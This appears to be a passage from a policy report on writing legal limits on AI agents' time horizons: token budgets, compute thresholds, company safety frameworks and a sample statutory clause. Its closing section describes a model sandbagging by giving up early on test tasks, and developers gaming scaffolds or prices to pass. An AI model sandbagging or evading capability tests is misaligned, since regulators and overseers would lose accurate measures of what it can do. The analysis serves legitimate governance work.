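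A regulator could adapt the idea to a legal test. Suppose half of the 186 runs near the line are unfinished at 50 million tokens. Continuing all 93 to a billion tokens would cost up to $88,000. Continuing a random fifth of them, and counting each as five runs, would cost about $18,000, but would widen the margin of error on the overall success rate to at least 11 percentage points either way. The model would also have to expect the larger budget from the start, because the early part of a long run is comparable with a short run only if the model doesn't plan around its budget (METR, 2026).

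### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

In June 2026, Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's o1, argued that the limit of current models' capabilities is unknown because measuring it costs too much. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also the title of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety. The talk proposed plotting performance against compute and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

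Safety tests typically run at under $100, while a state could spend $10 million, according to Brown's slides for a guest lecture at Stanford (2026). Brown also writes that the only way to know how a model behaves over months is to run it for months. Computation at the time of use has produced large gains before. Liu recounts in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture* that programs for poker and Go improved greatly when they could plan ahead before each move.

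Training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to the survey of testing costs. Giving each of the 186 runs near the line $10 million would cost $1.86 billion, at least 18 times as much. Brown is therefore right that nobody can measure the ceiling across a whole suite at prices a state could pay.

A legal limit only requires knowing whether the model crosses the line at a budget the law specifies. For an eight-hour line, a budget equal to the human cost would be $1,200 per run at $150 an hour. The 186 runs would then cost at most $223,000, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the training cost. A budget ten times as large, to allow for an attacker working in secret, would raise the maximum to $2.2 million, or 2% to 4.5% of the training cost. The share of total development cost is smaller still, because the training figure leaves out research staff and failed experiments.

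A test at a fixed line should also get cheaper as the price of a given capability falls, on the trend that Epoch AI found, because the tasks stay eight hours long. Testing for a model's ceiling doesn't get cheaper in the same way, since finding where each better model fails takes longer tasks. The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found suggest that models do reach a ceiling within a finite budget, at least on short tests.

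Spending more money can't shorten a test of behaviour over months, because splitting one long run among many machines makes it a different test. This hardly matters at an eight-hour threshold, since agents usually work several times faster than people, but it would matter a great deal at a threshold of several months of human work. The 19-day MirrorCode run already lasted longer than the ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5. A regulator would have to start such tests before the developer had finished the model, or accept a release before the results were in.

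### Who would pay

The token bill is small for a frontier company, and smaller than the list price suggests, because a developer running its own model pays only for the computation. The same bill could end a project at a university or a small firm that adapts another developer's model. A regulator could let these smaller developers rely on the original model's test unless they had substantially changed the model or its scaffold.

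A developer that runs its own test can afford generous budgets but has a strong incentive to choose a weak scaffold. The survey argues that independent testers, including academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists, now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. They also depend on the companies they test for access to private models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

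Splitting the costs would remove part of that dependence. The law could require the developer to supply the tokens without usage caps, while a regulator or an assigned tester chose the scaffold, the tasks and the budget. A levy on developers could pay for the human baselines and the reviewers. Even the $1.26 million for timing people on week-long tasks comes to $63,000 per model when spread over 20 models. The testers would have to keep those tasks secret and replace any that leaked, because a model trained on them would pass or fail for reasons unrelated to its horizon.

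## What laws and safety policies say about run-time compute, and how a definition could be written

Under the main AI laws, whether a model is regulated depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. Rules that mention run-time compute don't fix an amount. The EU's code of practice and the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for tests that bring out a model's best performance, but the company chooses the number of tokens, runs and submissions. A legal limit on time horizons would have to specify about ten such conditions itself. The size of the budget is the hardest to set, and the cost of paying a person to do the task is probably the best starting point.

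### Thresholds based on training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Providers of such models have extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses a threshold of 10^26. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement with much lower thresholds. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight for runs above 10^22, and ban post-training (further training after the main run) above 10^23.

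Under these thresholds, unlike any test of time horizons, a developer can know whether the law applies before the model exists, because it can work out its training compute in advance. But the thresholds go out of date. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, drafters of the EU's code wrote that they expected the systemic-risk duties to reach only about 5 to 15 providers. They doubted that the 10^25 threshold, which covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, would suit that purpose for long.

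A training-compute threshold cannot distinguish between a model given 2.5 million tokens at run time and the same model given 50 million, because its training compute is the same in both cases. In AISI's cyber tests, the horizon of the best models was seven times as long at the larger budget.

Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a developer using a tenth of the training compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or roughly 25 times as much, to reach the same score. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson was one to two orders of magnitude. The 1.4 may be slightly high, because the token counts behind it, 1.6 million and 111,000, differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

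Ord uses nearly the same exchange rate in his Forethought essay. In plain form:

E = T × M^0.7

Here T is the model's training compute, M is the factor by which a user scales up inference, and E is the training compute of a model that would perform as well without the extra inference. The exponent 0.7 is 1 divided by 1.4. AISI's two budgets differ by a factor of 20, which by this rule has the same effect as about eight times the training compute. With the larger budget, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's line, would perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the line.

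Ruiloba Portilla still thinks training thresholds are worth having, because extra inference eventually stops helping. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations reaches the level of a 10^27 model by using 10,000 times the inference, and Ruiloba Portilla doubts that any model could make use of so much. How well inference substitutes for training also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, while on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. Inference therefore seems a poorer substitute for training on the long, hard tasks that a time horizon limit is about.

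That is a good argument for keeping training thresholds to decide which developers a law covers. But they don't replace a limit on horizons, because a model above the threshold can have a short or a long horizon depending on its budget.

Ord suggests a fix with two thresholds. The law would cover every system above 10^26 FLOP, and also systems above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and makes the boundaries less clear. Nearly every leading model now gets this kind of post-training, so in practice only the lower threshold would matter.

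Companies can also use inference to make training data. A model works on problems at great length, and the developer uses the best results to train a new model that can reach similar answers with fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers do this repeatedly, but did find falling costs and smaller models, which would make it easier. If they do, a new model could reach with a small token budget the same time horizon that the previous model reached only with a large one.

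Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments limit the rate of inference as well as the amount of training. A rate limit caps operations per second, so the tokens available to a system grow with time. At a rate that allows 50 tokens a second, a system can use 4.3 million a day. The earlier example system, which crossed an eight-hour threshold at 21 million tokens, would reach that total in just under five days.

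A rate limit therefore slows long work without preventing it. Unlike a budget per run, it restricts parallel work, because a thousand subagents working at once would share one allowance. It would also give defenders more time to notice an attack. But the rule would have to define what counts as a single system, or a user could multiply the rate by dividing the work among several hosts.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

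Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin demanding information, access to models or recalls a year later. The code's safety chapter is still likely to matter beyond the companies that signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

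Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that a risk assessment should cover "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They also have to consider the software that others may build the model into. Both can change a system's time horizon after it has been tested, so the code comes closer to addressing run-time compute than a training threshold does.

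The more practical duty is in an appendix on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match both what potential misusers could do and how the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and adapting test-time compute.

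Those two standards can lead to very different budgets. A customer might spend $10 on a task, while Brown's hypothetical state attacker might spend $10 million. The code does not convert either amount into tokens, so a provider has to decide which misusers are realistic and how much they would pay. The institute's review of company reports found different approaches, with flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are ways of adapting test-time compute, but a regulator could not compare one with the other.

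The chapter also applies to providers of models, not to AI systems as such. An outside firm that writes a better scaffold has no duty under the chapter to report it. The model's provider is responsible only for what it could reasonably have foreseen.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the EU code and SB 53, including how it handles changes after a model's release. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further post-training, a riskier use or integration within OpenAI's own systems, or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if their capabilities "have not materially changed".

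A dispute over a time horizon could depend on that last phrase. If prices fell and customers started giving an old model twenty times as many tokens, the company could argue that the capability was there all along because the weights are the same. A regulator could reply that nobody had measured it. A definition that ties a horizon to a stated token budget would settle the argument, because the horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would then be different quantities.

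SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on their models, but they describe for themselves how they will test. OpenAI describes a catastrophic risk as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a company wrote a token budget into its framework, outsiders could check whether it kept to it, but a promise of "state-of-the-art evaluations" would hardly commit the company to any budget.

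A legislature could borrow a principle from OpenAI's framework. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under a law with the same presumption, an inconclusive test would count against the developer.

### The companies' own safety policies

Of the three policies, only Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names inference compute directly. Testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google DeepMind also recognises that other actors may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so it uses alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. But "appropriate" does not specify an amount of compute, so it could describe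 a budget of 2.5 million tokens or 50 million.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), testers use the highest-capability settings, the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that rarely refuses. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify the number of tokens or runs. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it promises to reassess as techniques improve. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying it in September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

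Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific about tests. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in great detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy relies on regular risk reports and on arguments that outside reviewers can examine.

| Policy | Run-time compute in tests | What prompts a new assessment | A larger budget for the same weights |
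|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Appropriate" inference compute | First outside release, and later versions with material gains; lighter checks after post-training runs | Not a listed trigger, though the company also monitors models after release |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Highest-capability settings and best available scaffolds | New frontier models, much stronger agents, significant changes in deployment conditions, unexpectedly strong updates | Possibly a change in deployment conditions |
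| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Left open | A report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analysis of a "significantly more capable" model | Not a trigger for extra analysis, but the next regular report could cover it |

Most of these triggers depend on a change to the model. They would apply if a developer built a long, compute-heavy way of solving problems into new weights, because that takes a post-training run, but they might not apply if users got the same gain by raising a token limit. OpenAI's trigger for changed deployment conditions is the best suited to covering that second case, although its examples are fine-tuning, released weights and significant new features, and an internal safety group decides doubtful cases.

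One criterion in Anthropic's policy works like a budget. The company will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". For an eight-hour job at $150 an hour, that would allow up to $6,000. Of the three policies, this is the most useful precedent for a rule tied to human cost, and the factor of five allows for prices falling after the test.

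Anthropic can also meet the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before because AI is doing the research. This test avoids token budgets, but it was also open to interpretation. Anthropic first described it as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that readers found this wording unclear. About five weeks later, the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

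In November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet this criterion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report on the company that Anthropic had already met it. Days later Anthropic announced that it had, based mostly on what it expected from future models. A company and a careful outside reader can disagree about whether the company has met a voluntary threshold, and they will disagree more when crossing it makes a product illegal.

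According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A ban on systems above a time horizon would create a much stronger incentive of this kind. This is the main reason to write test conditions into the law and to have somebody other than the developer apply them.

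### A line in hours

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was close to a legal threshold set in hours, because it called for autonomy tests on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, after a year under that policy, Anthropic reported several problems that any regulator who adopted a time horizon would also face.

Anthropic had replaced the tasks named in the policy with others it considered stronger, and it was unclear whether this required an amendment. Some of its evaluations, though not necessarily the ones on autonomy, lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n. The policy also called for tests with a safety buffer, so that a model would still be safe after a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also completed a round of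 tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not rush when eliciting what the model could do.

A statute would leave less room to improvise. If it named particular tasks, the regulator would need the power to replace them without new legislation. If it required a margin, the regulator would need a formula for it.

Other companies' rules set thresholds by comparison with a model instead of in hours. OpenAI now requires a new monitoring system whenever it trains or evaluates models "of Sol capability or higher" with tools. A legislature could similarly ban systems that outperform a named reference model when both are tested under identical conditions. This would remove the need to measure how long tasks take people. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a new system could score below the reference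 model on a small token budget and above it on a large one, and the law would still have to specify the budget.

### What the definition has to state

The table lists the test conditions that can change the result, with wording a drafter could start from. It assumes that the law has already fixed the tasks, the people used for comparison and the required reliability.

| Condition | Possible wording |
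|---|---|
| Which tokens count | All text that the system reads or writes, including hidden reasoning and cached text, with cached text reported separately |
| Total budget | An amount for each task, covering all runs on that task |
| Compaction | The system may summarise its record, and the summaries count as tokens |
| Time limit | Long enough that no more than 1 run in 100 reaches it, unless the task itself has a deadline |
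| Runs and submissions | A stated maximum of each |
| Selection and feedback | Whether any correct answer counts or only the one finally chosen, and whether the system learns that an answer was wrong |
| Parallel agents | All copies and helper models draw on the same budget |
| Scaffold | Chosen by the regulator from several, including the best one the developer has |
| Compute for experiments | Charged to the same budget at a stated price |
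| Knowledge of the budget | The tester tells the system its budget and how the answers will be marked |

Most of these items need a decision more than research. The right rule for selection, for example, depends on which harm the legislature is worried about. A limit aimed at cyberattacks should count any correct answer, while one aimed at unsupervised work should count only the final answer.

A definition must also say whether each task gets the same budget or the budget is an average, which, as METR points out in a review of ways to measure AI agents, lets the system spend more on hard tasks. With 100 tasks at $100 each, a system that solves 80 easy ones for $5 apiece leaves $7,600 unspent under the fixed rule. Under a pooled budget of $10,000, it could spend $480 on each of the other 20. A pooled budget is more realistic, because a real user with a varied workload would also spend more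 on hard tasks. For a legal test of tasks near a single threshold, a separate budget for each task is easier to check and would give developers one fewer thing to optimise.

METR also recommends telling both the people and the agents their budget and scoring rule, since somebody who expects to work for a week plans differently from somebody with a day. If the contractors who set the human completion times are paid by the hour and have no deadline, they may take longer than the people the legislature had in mind, which would make the AI system's horizon look longer.

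### Four ways to set the budget

The earlier example system had a horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and an elasticity of 0.65. Under an eight-hour limit, the result depends on which of four rules sets the budget.

With a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, the system's time horizon is 2 hours, so it complies. If the budget equals what a person would cost, it is $1,200, and the system exceeds the legal limit after spending about $19, so it breaks the law. If the rule tests at the largest budget the provider allows, the time horizon is 7.7 hours when the provider stops runs at 20 million tokens and 14 hours when it stops them at 50 million. The plateau rule gives no result if the curve never flattens, and METR describes the measure as undefined in that case.

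The table compares the rules. The token costs are for the 186 runs near the legal line described earlier, at about $1 per million tokens.

| Rule | Coverage | How a developer could game it | Token bill | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap (2.5 million tokens) | Misses what larger budgets bring out | Train the model to work slowly and do well only beyond the cap | About $470 | High, since everyone knows the number in advance |
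| Plateau (50 million tokens, checked at 200 million) | Good where the curve flattens | Supply a scaffold in which the model gives up early | About $47,000 | Low, since experts can disagree about whether a curve is flat |
| Human cost ($1,200 per task) | Good for commercial use, weaker for attackers who would pay more | Raise the price of tokens before the test | Up to $223,000 | Moderate, if the law fixes the wage and how to find the price |
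| Provider's maximum (20 million tokens) | Good for hosted models, none for published weights | Set a low official maximum that users can get round | About $3,700 | High for the test, low for enforcement |

With a fixed cap, two laboratories could run the same test and expect similar results, and a developer could check its own model during training. But the legislature would have to keep raising the cap as models learned to use larger budgets, so a fixed cap is better suited to a figure that the regulator publishes every year than to the only legal test.

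Testing at the provider's maximum is attractive because it ties the test to the product, and because the EU code's phrase about resources available at inference time already points in this direction. A provider could accept a low maximum to make the test cheaper, but would have to pay for a more demanding test if it wanted to sell long runs. This approach has the same weakness as a token-limited certificate, which is that the host sees individual requests rather than whole tasks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring systems, which inspect what models do while they train or use tools, add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor. Working out which sessions belong to one job would probably need similar inspection.

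The plateau rule needs a default for systems whose curves keep rising. The legislature could presume that such a system exceeds the limit. This would cover both the example system and a weak one whose horizon rose only from ten minutes to twelve. A narrower presumption would apply only if the measured horizon was already within, say, a factor of four of the limit.

The cost of paying a human to do the same task seems the best basis for a general limit. It covers parallel agents and experiments as well as tokens, and it provides a natural stopping point, which a search for a plateau in performance does not. In a law aimed at attackers, the legislature might multiply the amount by five, as in Anthropic's threshold, or by ten.

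METR's review also describes a measure that fixes the score and finds the smallest budget that reaches it. A regulator could publish the price at which a system first completes half of a set of eight-hour tasks, which would be $19 for the example system. This price is more informative than a pass or fail, since a system that needs $1,100 is much closer to the limit than one that needs $19. Regulators could also see how quickly older systems were approaching the limit as prices fell. The measure can't replace the legal budget, because the law would still need to state the price below which a system becomes illegal.

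### A sample clause

The following clause uses the budget tied to human cost. The "Authority" is whichever regulator tests AI systems.

> 1. No one may sell or use an AI system that exceeds the eight-hour limit.
> 2. A system exceeds the limit unless the Authority's tests show, with 95% confidence, that it completes fewer than half of the tasks in the Schedule. Each task in the Schedule must take a qualified person about eight hours.
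> 3. On each task, the system may spend up to the hourly wage in the Schedule multiplied by the number of hours the task takes a qualified person. All tokens that the system and any helper models read or write count towards this amount, as does computation for experiments. Both are charged at the lowest price available to any customer on the day of the test.
> 4. The Authority may divide the amount among several runs. The system may submit up to five answers in total, and it completes the task if any of them is correct. The Authority must not tell the system whether an answer is correct.
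> 5. The Authority must tell the system its budget and these rules, allow it to summarise its record, and set a time limit that no more than 1 run in 100 reaches.
> 6. The Authority chooses the scaffold. The developer must supply its best scaffold and a version of the system that does not refuse the tasks.

Subsection 2 uses the system's measured success rate on eight-hour tasks instead of METR's fitted curve, so careless slips on five-minute tasks can't change the result. It also places the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is heavy when the suite is small. With 31 tasks, six runs of each and the spread of results that METR saw for GPT-5, a system would have to score below about 37% to pass. With 124 tasks, it would have to score below about 44%. This would give developers a reason to pay for more tasks, which the Authority needs anyway.

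Subsection 5 is harder to comply with than it looks. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600, so a $1,200 run at the same rate of spending would last almost nine days. The Authority would need test machines that stay up, and access to the model, for that long.

### How a developer could get round it

The price in subsection 3 is a weak point. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers and so no lowest price. A company could also offer a model only in an expensive fast mode until the test was over, or put discounts into private contracts. The Authority could estimate what it would cost to host the model on rented hardware and use that figure whenever it was lower. But it would need to know the model's size, which developers usually keep secret.

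A developer might also make the system do worse on the test, most crudely by having it refuse tasks. A system that could complete 60% of the tasks but refused one in five at random would score 48%. Subsection 6 rules this out, but a model that has learned to give up early on tasks like those in the Schedule would look like an ordinary weak model. The model might do this without its developer's knowledge. OpenAI calls the behaviour sandbagging and plans either to find tests that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. The clause has no such fallback, and adding one would let the Authority ban a system based on a result it never produced.

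The scaffold rule covers only scaffolds the developer has, so a company could let a partner or volunteers build the best one and truthfully tell the Authority it had nothing better. The Authority could publish its own scaffold and pay a reward to anyone who beat it by a clear margin, at least for models that people can already buy. For an unreleased model, the only people with access would have a reason not to report a better scaffold.

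A system can also pass the test without cheating and still be more capable in use, because the clause does not cover someone who spends ten times the human cost or checks 500 answers instead of five. If a system with a horizon just under eight hours still had an elasticity of 0.31 at that level of spending, ten times the money would raise its horizon to about 16 hours. The curve may well have flattened by then, but the Authority would not have tested that.

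The choice of tasks leaves another gap. If the Schedule contains software and cybersecurity tasks, a system built for laboratory biology could do a month's work in its own field and still fail most of the Schedule. Separate schedules for each field would fix this, but the human baselines would cost several times as much. A small developer might reasonably object to paying for tests in fields where its product isn't used.

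The limit would also loosen over time unless the law defined "a qualified person". Most professionals in these fields now work with AI assistants. If a developer persuaded a court to time them as they normally work, a task that once took eight hours might take two and drop out of the Schedule. Fewer AI systems could complete the harder tasks that remained, so the limit would permit more capable systems as AI made people faster. The definition therefore has to measure people working without AI help, even as such people become harder to find.
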